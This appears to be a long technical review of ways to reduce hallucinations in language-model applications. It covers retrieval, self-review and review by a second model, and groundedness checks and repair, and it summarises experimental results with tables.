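| GPT-5.2-thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2-thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

For GPT-5.2-thinking, nearly all of the improvement came from better references. With search, readers could almost always find the cited source, but almost half of all claims still went beyond what the source contained. Search also helped somewhat with content, because more references were correct to begin with. Among claims with a correct reference, the unsupported share fell from 66% to 49%, compared with a fall from 74% to 24% for Claude Opus 4.5.

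The difference between the models may come from the sources they used. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited many more encyclopaedias, while GPT more often found research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved, so they may have had little more than a title and a summary. If that is the cause, Claude's lower rate reflects easier sources as much as more careful reading, and an application that downloads papers and converts them to text could narrow the gap. An application that searches its own documents avoids this problem because it already has the full text.

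### Whether the passages contain the answer

Retrieval can only help if the search finds the evidence needed to answer the question. Jain and Vedam tested this by deleting one of the five passages from the prompt and asking the question again. Where possible, they chose a passage that the model had cited and that came from an article known to contain the evidence. Accuracy on the HotpotQA questions fell from 58.5% to 28.5%, which removed about five sixths of the benefit of retrieval.

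One question asked for the population of the county that contains Brown State Fishing Lake. With the passage on Brown County, Kansas, the model gave the correct figure of 9,984. Without it, the model answered "Unknown" with a stated confidence of zero. That is the ideal response, but it can't have been typical, because average confidence in wrong answers was high.

The stronger model, GPT-5.2, lost less accuracy, perhaps because it could fill more gaps from memory. It fell from 69% to 48% on 100 questions of the same kind. On a second set of questions, 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen-3 8B fell from 54% to 39%.

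Deleting passages one at a time can make them look less important than they are. Jain and Vedam found 51 questions for which the search had returned at least two supporting passages. For seven of these, the model's answer stayed the same when either passage was deleted alone but changed when both were deleted. A developer who tested each passage separately would have concluded that neither mattered.

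The concept of sufficient context, from Joren and colleagues, suggests a simple safeguard in which the application declines whenever the retrieved text is insufficient. This would lose many right answers, because the leading models of 2024 still got 35–62% of such questions right. If 200 of 1,000 questions fell into this group, declining them all would give up 70 to 124 right answers. The other 76 to 130 questions would have led to wrong answers or abstentions, and the rule would help only with the wrong answers, since the model would have declined the rest anyway. That may be worthwhile for drug doses but hardly for film dates.

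Relying on a model to decline questions it can't answer is risky where documents are scarce. In a separate test, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and others real but obscure. The models were more likely to decline questions about the invented items. They tended to guess about the obscure ones, possibly because their training data contained traces of them. A search is also likely to find least on these obscure subjects.

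### Irrelevant and conflicting passages

A search usually returns some passages that are irrelevant to the answer. To measure the harm these do, Jain and Vedam replaced the key passage with a related one that did not contain the evidence. Accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 28.5% when they deleted the passage, a difference of three questions in 200. GPT-5.2 scored 49% with the replacement and 48% with the deletion. In another test of about 99 questions, accuracy was 35.4% whether the replacement was random, similar to the question or similar to the missing passage. Most of the loss in accuracy therefore came from the missing evidence, and the irrelevant text added little. Adding a second copy of the key passage did not change accuracy.

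The prompts in these tests held only five passages, so the results are weak evidence about prompts with fifty. The results also concern passages that merely fail to help, and a passage that seems to answer the question is more dangerous. When Jain and Vedam swapped a passage in a question about a manga illustrator's birth year, the model's answer changed from 1970 to 1968 and its stated confidence rose from 0.5 to 0.9, although the correct year was 1962.

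In *When Retrieval Hurts*, Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026) studied a case where such passages are common. They had LLaVA-1.5, a general model that accepts images and text, write reports on 100 chest X-rays. In one condition it saw only the X-ray. In another it also received radiologists' reports on the three most similar X-rays, all from other patients. In a third it received reports chosen to disagree with the X-ray. Software listed the medical findings in each generated report and compared them with those in the radiologist's report on the same X-ray.

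| What the model received | Clinical F1 | Reports with an unsupported finding |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray only | 0.201 | 32% |
| X-ray and reports on similar X-rays | 0.402 | 80% |
| X-ray and mismatched reports | 0.043 | 98% |

Clinical F1 combines the precision and recall of the findings into a score from 0 to 1. Retrieval doubled this score but also more than doubled the share of reports with a false finding, which F1 alone would not reveal. Both increased because the model missed most findings when it worked from the X-ray alone, and the retrieved reports led it to mention many more conditions, some of them present and some not. In 55 of the 100 cases, retrieval led the model to include a correct finding that it had otherwise left out.

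Some of the false findings might have matched the retrieved reports by coincidence. To estimate how often that happens, Idoko and colleagues compared the reports the model wrote from the X-ray alone with the retrieved reports, which it had not seen. In 18% of cases, a false finding also appeared in the retrieved reports, compared with 76% when the model had seen them.

When a mismatched report contradicted the X-ray, the generated report nearly always followed the mismatched text. A milder conflict arises when a hotel assistant's search returns both last year's refund policy and this year's.

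The search often produced such conflicts even when nobody arranged them. It matched 24 of the 28 X-rays with no disease to at least one report that described disease. Idoko and colleagues explain that the similarity score mostly reflects anatomy and how the image was taken, so a healthy chest and a diseased one can score as very similar.

This was a small pilot with an older general model and only 400 X-rays to search. It also used retrieval in an unusual way, because it gave the model other patients' reports, which can never be evidence about the current patient. This is like giving a hotel assistant other guests' bookings as examples, rather than the hotel policy that is evidence about a guest's refund. Applications that retrieve old support tickets or past cases run the same risk.

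### Copying from the passages

The model in the X-ray study copied wording from the retrieved reports, not just ideas. In 95% of the reports written with retrieval, Idoko and colleagues found at least eight consecutive words that appeared in a retrieved report but not in the correct one. The longest copied run in a report was typically 17 words, and in one case 70. None of the reports written without retrieval contained such a run, so the matches were not just stock radiology phrases. The copied text included "right breast is absent" and the position of another patient's catheter.

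An assistant that repeats the current refund policy word for word is probably doing better than one that paraphrases it. Copying is a problem when the passage describes someone else's case or an outdated rule, because the copied sentence is then wrong despite being specific and fluent.

One remedy is to remove such passages before they reach the model, which the railway assistant's similarity threshold is meant to do. In the X-ray study, such a threshold would not have helped. The top similarity score averaged 0.944 in cases where retrieval caused a false finding and 0.941 in cases where it didn't. From the least similar quarter of cases to the most similar, the share with such a finding was 80%, 80%, 60% and 84%. Nearly all the X-rays resembled one another, with top scores between 0.860 and 0.979.

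Selecting reports by diagnosis worked much better in a simulation. Idoko and colleagues kept only reports whose list of conditions overlapped sufficiently with the correct list for the X-ray. The number of unsupported findings in the retrieved text fell from 2.18 to 0.84 per case, while coverage of the correct findings stayed at 60%. However, the selection used the correct diagnosis, which no application would have in advance. When they used the model's own reading of the X-ray instead, coverage fell to 16%. They conclude that the filter would need a separate, specialised X-ray classifier. Filtering is easier for a hotel chain, which knows which policy is in force and can exclude the old one by date before the search.

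## Self-review: whether a model improves its own answers

Retrieval gives a model facts it may lack. Self-review adds no outside information, so it can only help the model make better use of what it already has. This is plausible for tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one, as when someone who can't solve a sudoku can still see that a row contains two sevens. It is less plausible for tasks such as recalling the year of a battle, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as giving it.

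### Three procedures

In the simplest procedure, the application sends the question and the draft back to the model and asks for a revised answer.

*Self-Refine* (2023), by Madaan and colleagues, separates criticism from revision. A model writes a draft, gives feedback on it in response to a second prompt, and follows that feedback to write a new version in response to a third. The last two steps repeat until the answer meets a stopping condition. In one example, a user mentions an interest in table tennis and the model gives a bland reply. The model notes in its feedback that the reply contains no information about the sport, and its next version is more engaging.

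*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) replaces general criticism with specific questions. The model drafts an answer, lists questions that could expose mistakes in it, answers those questions, and writes a final version that accounts for any discrepancies. In the "factored" variant, the model answers each question in a separate context, so the draft can't influence those answers.

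In the hotel case, one such question might be "How late can a guest cancel for free?" A model that answers from memory may give a common industry rule, such as 24 hours, and so confirm the mistaken €360 refund. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns of this problem in engineering, where the right answer often depends on detailed and recently updated information.

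### The dispute over the early results

Both methods reportedly improved answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) then examined self-review, which it called intrinsic self-correction. It found that models struggled to correct their reasoning and sometimes did worse after the review.

Part of the disagreement was about how to run a fair test. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) summarises the objection that some of the reported gains depended on oracle labels, which use the answer key to mark each answer as right or wrong. If these labels are used to send only the wrong answers to review, the review can't spoil a right one. The reviewer in the earlier example, which lowered a model's accuracy from 98% to 96.6%, would appear to raise it to 98.6% with oracle labels.

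When the model's first choice is wrong, the label also rules it out, so a model guessing again on a four-option question has a one-in-three chance of being right. An application in use has no answer key, so these gains disappear.

*When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), a survey by Kamoi and colleagues, found no earlier work in which models corrected their own answers on general tasks by prompting themselves for feedback. Self-correction worked with reliable external feedback, after large-scale training in self-correction, and on a few tasks exceptionally suited to it.

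### Answers that are easy to check

In June 2026, Stav and colleagues examined which tasks suit self-review. They tested Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and a model listed as "Gemini Pro", which was Gemini 3 Pro Preview on some benchmarks and Gemini 2.5 Pro on others. The models had no tools, labels or human feedback. Taken together, they improved on all six benchmarks with self-review, but the size of the gain varied greatly.

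The table compares logic puzzles with multiple-choice questions. In the logic puzzles, known as SAT, the model has to set variables to true or false so that a long logical formula is true. The multiple-choice questions are from BBEH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks. All figures are percentages of all questions.

| Task and model | Right before review | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right after review |
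|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles: Mistral Large | 34.6 | 32.5 | 2.1 | 65.0 |
| Logic puzzles: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 93.6 |
| Logic puzzles: DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 92.7 |
| Logic puzzles: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7 | 22.6 | 0.4 | 82.9 |
| Logic puzzles: Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 97.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Multiple choice: Mistral Large | 27.8 | 8.5 | 9.8 | 26.5 |
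| Multiple choice: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 35.0 | 12.8 | 13.3 | 34.5 |
| Multiple choice: DeepSeek V3.1 | 39.0 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 42.8 |
| Multiple choice: Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 42.0 | 15.5 | 9.8 | 47.8 |
| Multiple choice: Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 84.0 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 85.1 |

Mistral Large nearly doubled its accuracy on the logic puzzles. It corrected half of its wrong answers and changed only 6% of its right answers to wrong ones. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions fell by half a point. It corrected a fifth of its wrong answers but changed more than a third of its right answers to wrong ones.

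The likely reason is that the logic puzzles are easy to check. Finding values that satisfy a long formula is hard, but to test a proposed set, the model only has to substitute the values and look for a part of the formula that comes out false. If it finds one, the answer is wrong; otherwise, it has good reason to keep the answer. Few multiple-choice reasoning questions allow such a test, so the model usually has to solve the problem again, and if its two attempts disagree, it has little basis for choosing between them.

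Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, is an extreme case. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 11% of the multiple-choice questions right at first and 13.5% after reviewing its answers. The review replaced about three quarters of its original right answers with wrong ones, but corrected a larger number of wrong answers. With so many answers changing, the model was probably guessing both times.

The same pattern appeared within BBEH. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate each type of task for how easy its answers were to verify and how much reasoning it required. Types with higher ratings tended to show larger gains, with a rank correlation of 0.65 for verifiability and 0.54 for reasoning. Tasks that scored low on both, such as recommending films, showed little gain or a loss. Because the ratings are language models' judgments, these results support the pattern but don't prove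 it.

Self-review can also lead a model to change answers needlessly. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives a one-word clue to several target words, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its clue on review in about 99% of turns, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. A developer can watch for this without an answer key by counting how often the review changes the draft.

These results weaken the negative conclusion of 2023 and 2024 but don't overturn it. The largest gains came on puzzles that an ordinary program can check perfectly with almost no computation, so an application would hardly need a model to review them. The experiments also left out long answers, summaries and code. In the hotel case, a reviewer given the policy could check that two nights at €180 minus one night's charge leaves €180, but it would have no comparable way to check whether the policy was still in force.

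### How often review must succeed

*Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested Chain-of-Verification with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, on three sets of difficult questions. The method corrected 40.8% of wrong answers and made 7.5% of right answers wrong.

If those two rates stayed constant, the review would help only models with accuracy below about 84%. Accuracy of 60% would rise to 71.8%, and accuracy of 95% would fall to 89.9%. The rates probably change with the model and the questions, so the break-even point is only a rough guide. RARR, a method that also searches for evidence, corrected 47.1% of wrong answers and made 4.5% of right ones wrong, which moves the break-even point to about 91%. The exact figures deserve some caution because the paper's text and its main table give different gains for Chain-of-Verification on one set of science questions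 (23.24 and 18.85 points).

Recognising an error and repairing it are different skills. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models the school mathematics problems that each had got wrong. Claude 3 Haiku identified only 10% of its 148 wrong solutions as wrong, yet it corrected 29% when asked to verify and fix them. Evidently, a model can fix a mistake without noticing it, by solving the problem again. GPT-3.5 identified 82% of its 168 wrong solutions but corrected only 27%, so a model can evidently also notice a mistake without being able to fix it.

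With up to three rounds of checking and solving again, the share corrected rose to 61% for Claude 3 Haiku and 68% for GPT-3.5. These figures have the same weakness as the early studies. Every solution in the correction test was wrong, so the test didn't measure how many right answers the same prompts would make wrong. GPT-3.5's 82% is equally hard to interpret without a false alarm rate.

Li also argues that stronger models make "deeper" errors, which resist correction. The strongest of the three, DeepSeek-Chat, corrected 5 of its 30 errors, or 17%. Thirty errors are too few to support the claim, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35% and includes the rates of both weaker models.

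### The self-correction blind spot

A model that doesn't correct its own error may lack the knowledge to recognise it, or it may have the knowledge and fail to use it. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) separated these possibilities by placing the same error in two positions for the same question. In one condition, the user's message contained the error, for example that 1 + 1 is 3, and the model replied. In the other, Tsui inserted the error into the model's own answer and let the model continue writing.

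The blind spot is the proportion of the model's success that disappears when the error is its own:

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error ÷ accuracy after the user's error)

A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its accuracy falls when an error is its own rather than the user's. For example, a model that reaches the right answer 60% of the time after the user's error but 21% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, on problems ranging from trivial sums to multi-step mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger commercial model, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

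Training appears to cause much of the blind spot. Developers train ordinary chat models mostly on polished example answers, and Tsui found that a typical one contains no words such as "wait" or "hold on" that might introduce a correction. Training a small Llama model on 5,306 examples that did contain corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the average blind spot by 89% without any training. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot.

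The 64.5% comes from errors that Tsui inserted, chosen so that models could often correct them, so it doesn't measure the share of errors that models miss in ordinary use. When the models' own errors were presented as the user's, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. Some of the rest were probably beyond the models' knowledge. The main tests always contained an error, so they don't show how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer.

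An application can easily present a draft as someone else's work by reviewing it in a new session. The medical image study *Verification Mirage* tested six fairly small open models this way, and they still accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average.

The models were also more lenient towards their own errors. Each model judged wrong answers from all six models without knowing which had written them. After adjusting for each model's general leniency and how convincing its errors were, *Verification Mirage* found that the odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had written the answer itself. A model that accepts half of other models' errors would therefore accept 70–90% of its own.

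When the models answered the question again without seeing their earlier wrong answer, they still gave the same answer or a compatible one 79.0% of the time. This suggests that many of the errors came from how the models read the image, so a second reading reproduced them.

When models reviewed their own answers over five rounds, each using its own verdicts as feedback, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. A more elaborate procedure turned each disputed answer into a narrow question about the image. This cut the share of initially wrong answers that the models accepted at some point from 87.7% to 42.7%, but accuracy ended at 41.3%, almost exactly where it had started.

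Medical images are a hard test, and the five models compared had false acceptance rates 22 to 34 percentage points lower on general images. The finding that models favour their own errors may therefore be more likely to hold for other tasks than the 71.0% figure.

### Review by another model

If models favour their own errors, one remedy is to have a different model review the answers. Lu and colleagues compared self-review with review by another model in a study of 37 models. Their main comparison covers 21 open models from four families (Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1) and nine sets of problems. Verifier gain, the measure of a check's benefit, was smallest when a model checked its own answers, somewhat larger when it checked answers from another model in its family, and largest when it checked answers from a different family.

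Models more often accepted wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own. Checking again helped more with mathematics and logic than with questions of factual knowledge.

Reasoning models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers. Lu and colleagues suggest that this is because these models already check their work while answering. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek, compared with 1–2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. These phrases don't prove that a model actually checked its work, but the explanation fits the small blind spots that Tsui found in reasoning models.

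Part of the advantage of cross-family review may come from including weaker models, whose answers leave more room for improvement. A model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most ten percentage points from checking itself, while its cross-family score is an average over models of many strengths. This effect cannot directly explain why similar models accept more of each other's wrong answers, although strong models may both resemble one another and make errors that are harder to spot.

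### A different model or a better one

A second model might help because it is different from the first or because it is better at reviewing. Developers need to know which matters more when choosing between a stronger model from the same company and a competitor's model that is only as good as the first.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, October 2026) reports an experiment on 30 texts written by Claude Opus 4.6: code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts. Each text contained five planted errors. Claude reviewed the texts either in the original session or in a new one. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash also reviewed them. The main comparison gave each text two reviews and counted the planted errors that at least one review found. The last two rows of the table leave out one text because a review of it failed.

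| Pair of reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two by Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude Opus 4.6, one by GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |
| Two by GPT-5.4 | 76 of 145 (52.4%) |
| One by Claude Opus 4.6, one by GPT-5.4 (same 145 errors) | 82 of 145 (56.6%) |

Replacing one of Claude's reviews with one from GPT-5.4 added 14 percentage points. This gain could come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer of these texts rather than from combining different models, because two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair. The gap was 4.1 points (95% confidence interval −2.1 to 10.3) and may be due to chance.

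Single reviews also don't settle whether using a model from another company is enough by itself to improve the review. On F1, which combines precision and recall, GPT-5.4 scored 32.3% and Claude in a new session scored 28.6%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Flash, also from a different company, scored 24.0%, lower than Claude reviewing its own work in the original session (27.1%).

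Scores also varied with the type of text. Claude in a new session scored highest on code, while on tutorials every arrangement with another company's model beat every arrangement with Claude alone. Song did not test these differences for significance.

Claude did not benefit significantly from reviewing its answers in a new session instead of the original one. A second round of self-review in the same session lowered the score to 21.7%, significantly below the score for a single review in a new session.

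The data have serious problems, which Song describes. Claude's reviews survive only as transcribed files, without the original output. Song discarded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had created the files. Software matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors, and nobody checked the matches by hand. The software compared keywords with descriptions in Korean, although 20 of Claude's 30 reviews in the main comparison were in English. It may therefore have missed some of Claude's correct findings, which would make the second model look more useful than it was.

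Claude's three runs in new sessions also varied widely, finding 56, 37 and 29 of the 150 errors. The main comparison used the best of these runs for the mixed pair. Mixed pairs from other runs found as few as 44.7% of the errors, and pairs of Claude reviews found as few as 30.0%. The experiment is modest evidence that a strong second model finds additional errors, but it doesn't show why.

*Verification Mirage* remains the best evidence that using a different model as the reviewer helps in itself, because it adjusted for each checker's general leniency and still found that models were more lenient towards their own errors. The reviewer's ability must matter too, since it can't correct errors it can't recognise. A capable model from another family is therefore the safest choice, but it is still far from an independent check. Song cites a finding by Kim and colleagues that, on one leaderboard,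 when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

### The cost in extra calls

A plain answer takes one call to the model. Answering and then revising takes two, and adding a separate critique takes three. Self-Refine adds two calls per round, so three rounds take seven calls in total. Factored Chain-of-Verification needs one call each for the draft, the list of questions and the final version, plus one to answer each question. An answer with ten claims and one question per claim would take 13 calls. The application can send the ten questions at the same time to reduce the wait, but each call still costs money.

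Tie and colleagues measured the cost on 150 mathematics problems in tokens, the word fragments by which providers bill for text:

| Method | Tokens per problem | Calls | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 791 | 1.0 | 68.5% |
| Single answer with step-by-step reasoning | 1,804 | 1.0 | 69.5% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 2,019 | 1.0 | 75.0% |
| Reflexion without tools, another form of self-review | 1,460 | 3.5 | 72.8% |
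| RARR, with search | 533 | 2.0 | 76.3% |

The table lists Chain-of-Verification as a single call, presumably because all its steps ran in one prompt, so the factored variant would need more calls. Chain-of-Verification used about two and a half times as many tokens as a single answer and solved 6.5 more problems per hundred, or roughly 19,000 extra tokens for each additional right answer. That gain is only about ten of the 150 problems tested, and the smaller differences in the table could easily be chance.

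Reasoning models gain less from self-review. Tie and colleagues found that extra correction methods gave these models only marginal gains and took more time. Even on the easily checked logic puzzles of Stav and colleagues, the second call changed Gemini 3 Pro Preview's result on only 3% of puzzles, though the model reached a perfect score.

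## Detecting and repairing unsupported claims before release

A groundedness checker checks each claim in an answer against the source documents before the user sees the answer. The application can then remove or correct claims that the sources don't support.

### How a groundedness checker works

Suppose the hotel assistant drafts this reply: "We will charge you for the first night. Your refund will arrive within five working days." Under the chain's policy, guests who cancel late pay for the first night, and refunds go to the card they booked with. The policy gives no time frame for refunds.

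The checker splits the reply into its two claims and searches the policy for text related to each. It then scores how well the source supports each claim. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ask a language model whether the source supports the claim and use the probabilities it gives to the words "Yes" and "No":

support score = P(Yes) ÷ [P(Yes) + P(No)]

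If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.72 and "No" 0.03 for the charge, the score is 0.96. If it gives 0.04 and 0.76 for the delivery time, the score is 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the first claim passes and the second fails.

The application can now delete the second sentence, replace it with the closest text in the policy ("Refunds go to the card used for the booking"), or have a model rewrite it ("Your refund will go to the card you booked with"). Microsoft's groundedness service offers automatic correction. In the company's example, the service changes "SuperWidget v2.1" to "SuperWidget v2.2" to match the source.

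A claim can fail this check and still be true, as the five working days might be. A claim copied from last year's policy would pass if the application had retrieved that policy. Fan and colleagues' judge for HalluHard works similarly, but it first has to find the cited sources on the web.

A check that takes less computation measures only how similar the answer is to the retrieved text. Shen (2026), in *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this on question-answering examples from RAGTruth, a collection of model answers in which people marked the unsupported passages. The best similarity measure had an AUROC of 0.589. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

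On Shen's combined score, GPT-4's hallucinated answers rated as better supported, on average, than its sound ones, but the test probably contained only about six hallucinated answers from GPT-4. One hallucinated answer, about cleaning under a laptop keyboard, got the top score for consistency because its wording closely followed the passages.

### Checking without a source

Applications with no source to check against can ask the model the same question several times and measure whether the answers agree, since guesses often differ from one attempt to the next. Farquhar, Kossen, Kuhn and Gal described the best-known method, semantic entropy, in *Nature* in 2024, building on work that Kuhn and colleagues had published a year earlier.

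The application collects, say, ten answers, and a second model groups those with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) gives the example of "It's Paris" and "Paris, I think". In the simplest version, p is the share of answers in each group, and

semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

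The entropy is 0 if all ten answers agree, 1.03 if they split into groups of five, three and two, and 2.30 if all ten differ. The application flags an answer when the entropy exceeds a chosen threshold.

This method misses errors that the model repeats. A model that lacks the hotel's policy, or has an outdated one in its prompt, might give the same wrong deadline ten times out of ten. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that all ten answers were identical for about 12% of one small Llama model's hallucinations.

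Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, collected 15 extra answers per question from four open models. Semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.82–0.92 when those answers varied, but only 0.36–0.54 when every answer repeated the same error, which is about as good as guessing or worse. This follows almost directly from the definition, because repeated errors have the lowest possible entropy, while some right answers vary a little and so score as more likely to be wrong.

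How often models repeat their errors therefore matters more than the AUROC. Tan and colleagues found that larger models made far fewer errors that varied between answers, but about as many repeated ones. If this holds for newer models, checking whether answers agree will catch a shrinking share of the remaining errors.

A second model can help detect errors that the first model repeats. The larger Llama3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. This figure isn't directly comparable to the 60% agreement between wrong models in the previous section, because the 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% also counts questions that Llama got right. Tan and colleagues trained an error detector on a second model's internal states, which improved the detection of repeated errors for all four models. Developers can do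 this only with models whose internal states they can read.

### Catch rates and false alarms

*Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Amazon, tested both kinds of check on answers that people had labelled. The answers came from the question-answering part of RAGTruth and from TRIVIA+, a new collection that includes much longer source documents. The sampling method was SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between an answer and several newly generated ones. The false alarm rates below are calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

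| Check | RAGTruth: catch rate | RAGTruth: false alarms | TRIVIA+: catch rate | TRIVIA+: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet compares answer with source | 85.6% | about 20% | 82.1% | about 29% |
| Mistral-7B, trained on labelled examples | 70.0% | about 9% | 77.2% | about 30% |
| Sampling with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 91.9% | about 73% | 72.8% | about 23% |
| Sampling with GPT-4-mini | 93.8% | about 77% | 83.5% | about 47% |

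About 18% of the RAGTruth answers in this test were hallucinated. Blocking every answer that Claude flagged after comparing it with the source would reduce that share to about 4%, but it would also block a fifth of the good answers.

Sampling did so badly on RAGTruth that it came close to flagging everything. The test may have been unfair, because Chen and colleagues drew only three new answers each time, and from models that had not written the RAGTruth answers. Some of the contradictions may reflect differences between models. But sampling has also done poorly elsewhere. *BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy on its own benchmark. A detector that combined semantic entropy with 30 other signals reached 0.825 on the same benchmark.

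Every check performed worse on long sources. When Claude did the comparison, F1 fell from 0.712 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on those over 5,000. The trained Mistral model's F1 fell from 0.725 to 0.504.

The origin of the errors mattered even more. The trained Mistral model reached an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, a test whose false answers GPT-3.5 had written on request, but only 0.671 and 0.663 on natural errors. A high score on deliberately written errors is therefore weak evidence that a check will work on natural ones.

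The wording of the question also matters. In *Just Ask Jev* (2026), asking specifically about faithfulness to the source raised one detector's AUROC on RAGTruth from 0.788 to 0.880.

Human labels aren't fully reliable either. Individual annotators for TRIVIA+ were right only about 77% of the time, so Chen and colleagues combined several votes. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) notes that when annotators rechecked 408 RAGTruth answers, the number of marked passages rose from 86 to 865. Some of the false alarms in these tests are probably real errors that the first annotators missed.

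### Deleting, replacing or rewriting

In August 2026, Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways to repair answers. They started with the 2,700 answers in RAGTruth's test set. A trained detector flagged 916 of them, and according to the human labels, 740 of these contained unsupported text and 176 did not. The detector missed another 203 hallucinated answers, so it caught 78.5% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flagged 10% of the others. This detector was the best of five training runs, one of which had failed.

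A second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, then checked the 7,926 claims in the flagged answers, and 3,014 scored below 0.5. Deletion removed all of them. Extraction replaced each one with the closest source text, or deleted it if the replacement failed a second check. Rewriting used a smaller model to write a new version and fell back on extraction, then deletion. The second check included a search for numbers, dates and names that were not in the source.

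One answer included the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the possible 15-year prison term but not the date. Deletion removed both details. Extraction inserted the source's sentence about the 15 years, and rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

| | Deletion | Extraction | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims rewritten | 0 | 0 | 913 |
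| Claims replaced with source text | 0 | 766 | 459 |
| Claims deleted | 3,014 | 2,248 | 1,642 |
| Share of text kept | 64% | about 75% | 80% |

Even the rewriting method deleted more than half of the claims that failed the check, and the text it kept wasn't always useful. In a restaurant description, extraction replaced a claim about the ambience with a complaint that the menu was "too scattered and overwhelming", and the study counts that complaint as retained content.

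The repairs also changed many answers that needed no repair. Mulakkayala and colleagues could match 6,921 claims to the human labels. The checker caught 85.8% of the unsupported claims and wrongly flagged 27% of the supported ones. Because supported claims were much more common, 60% of its flags were wrong.

These false alarms add up over a whole answer. If an answer contains nine supported claims and each has an independent 27% chance of being falsely flagged, there is only a 6% chance that none will be flagged. In the study, repair changed 83.5% of the answers that annotators had marked as clean. Deletion removed about a quarter of their text on average, and rewriting removed about a tenth.

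A stricter standard for flagging would help somewhat. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the false alarm rate to 19%, but also reduces the catch rate to 78.9%. An application that blocks answers instead of repairing them could also allow a few flags per answer. The method in *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) lets developers set the share of suspect passages above which an answer fails.

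### Three judges, three effects

Mulakkayala and colleagues measured the benefit by having three language models judge each of the 916 answers before and after repair. The table shows the share that each judge labelled as hallucinated.

| Judge | Before repair | After deletion | After extraction | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
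| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

Rewriting lowered the rate by 28.4 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 20.9 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma, although all three judges received the same answers and instructions. A developer who had used only Gemma as the judge would have concluded that rewriting was nearly useless.

Gemma's labels could show almost no improvement. It labelled 97.7% of the clean answers as hallucinated, so even if repair had made every answer as good as the clean ones, the share it labelled as hallucinated would have fallen by only 1.5 points.

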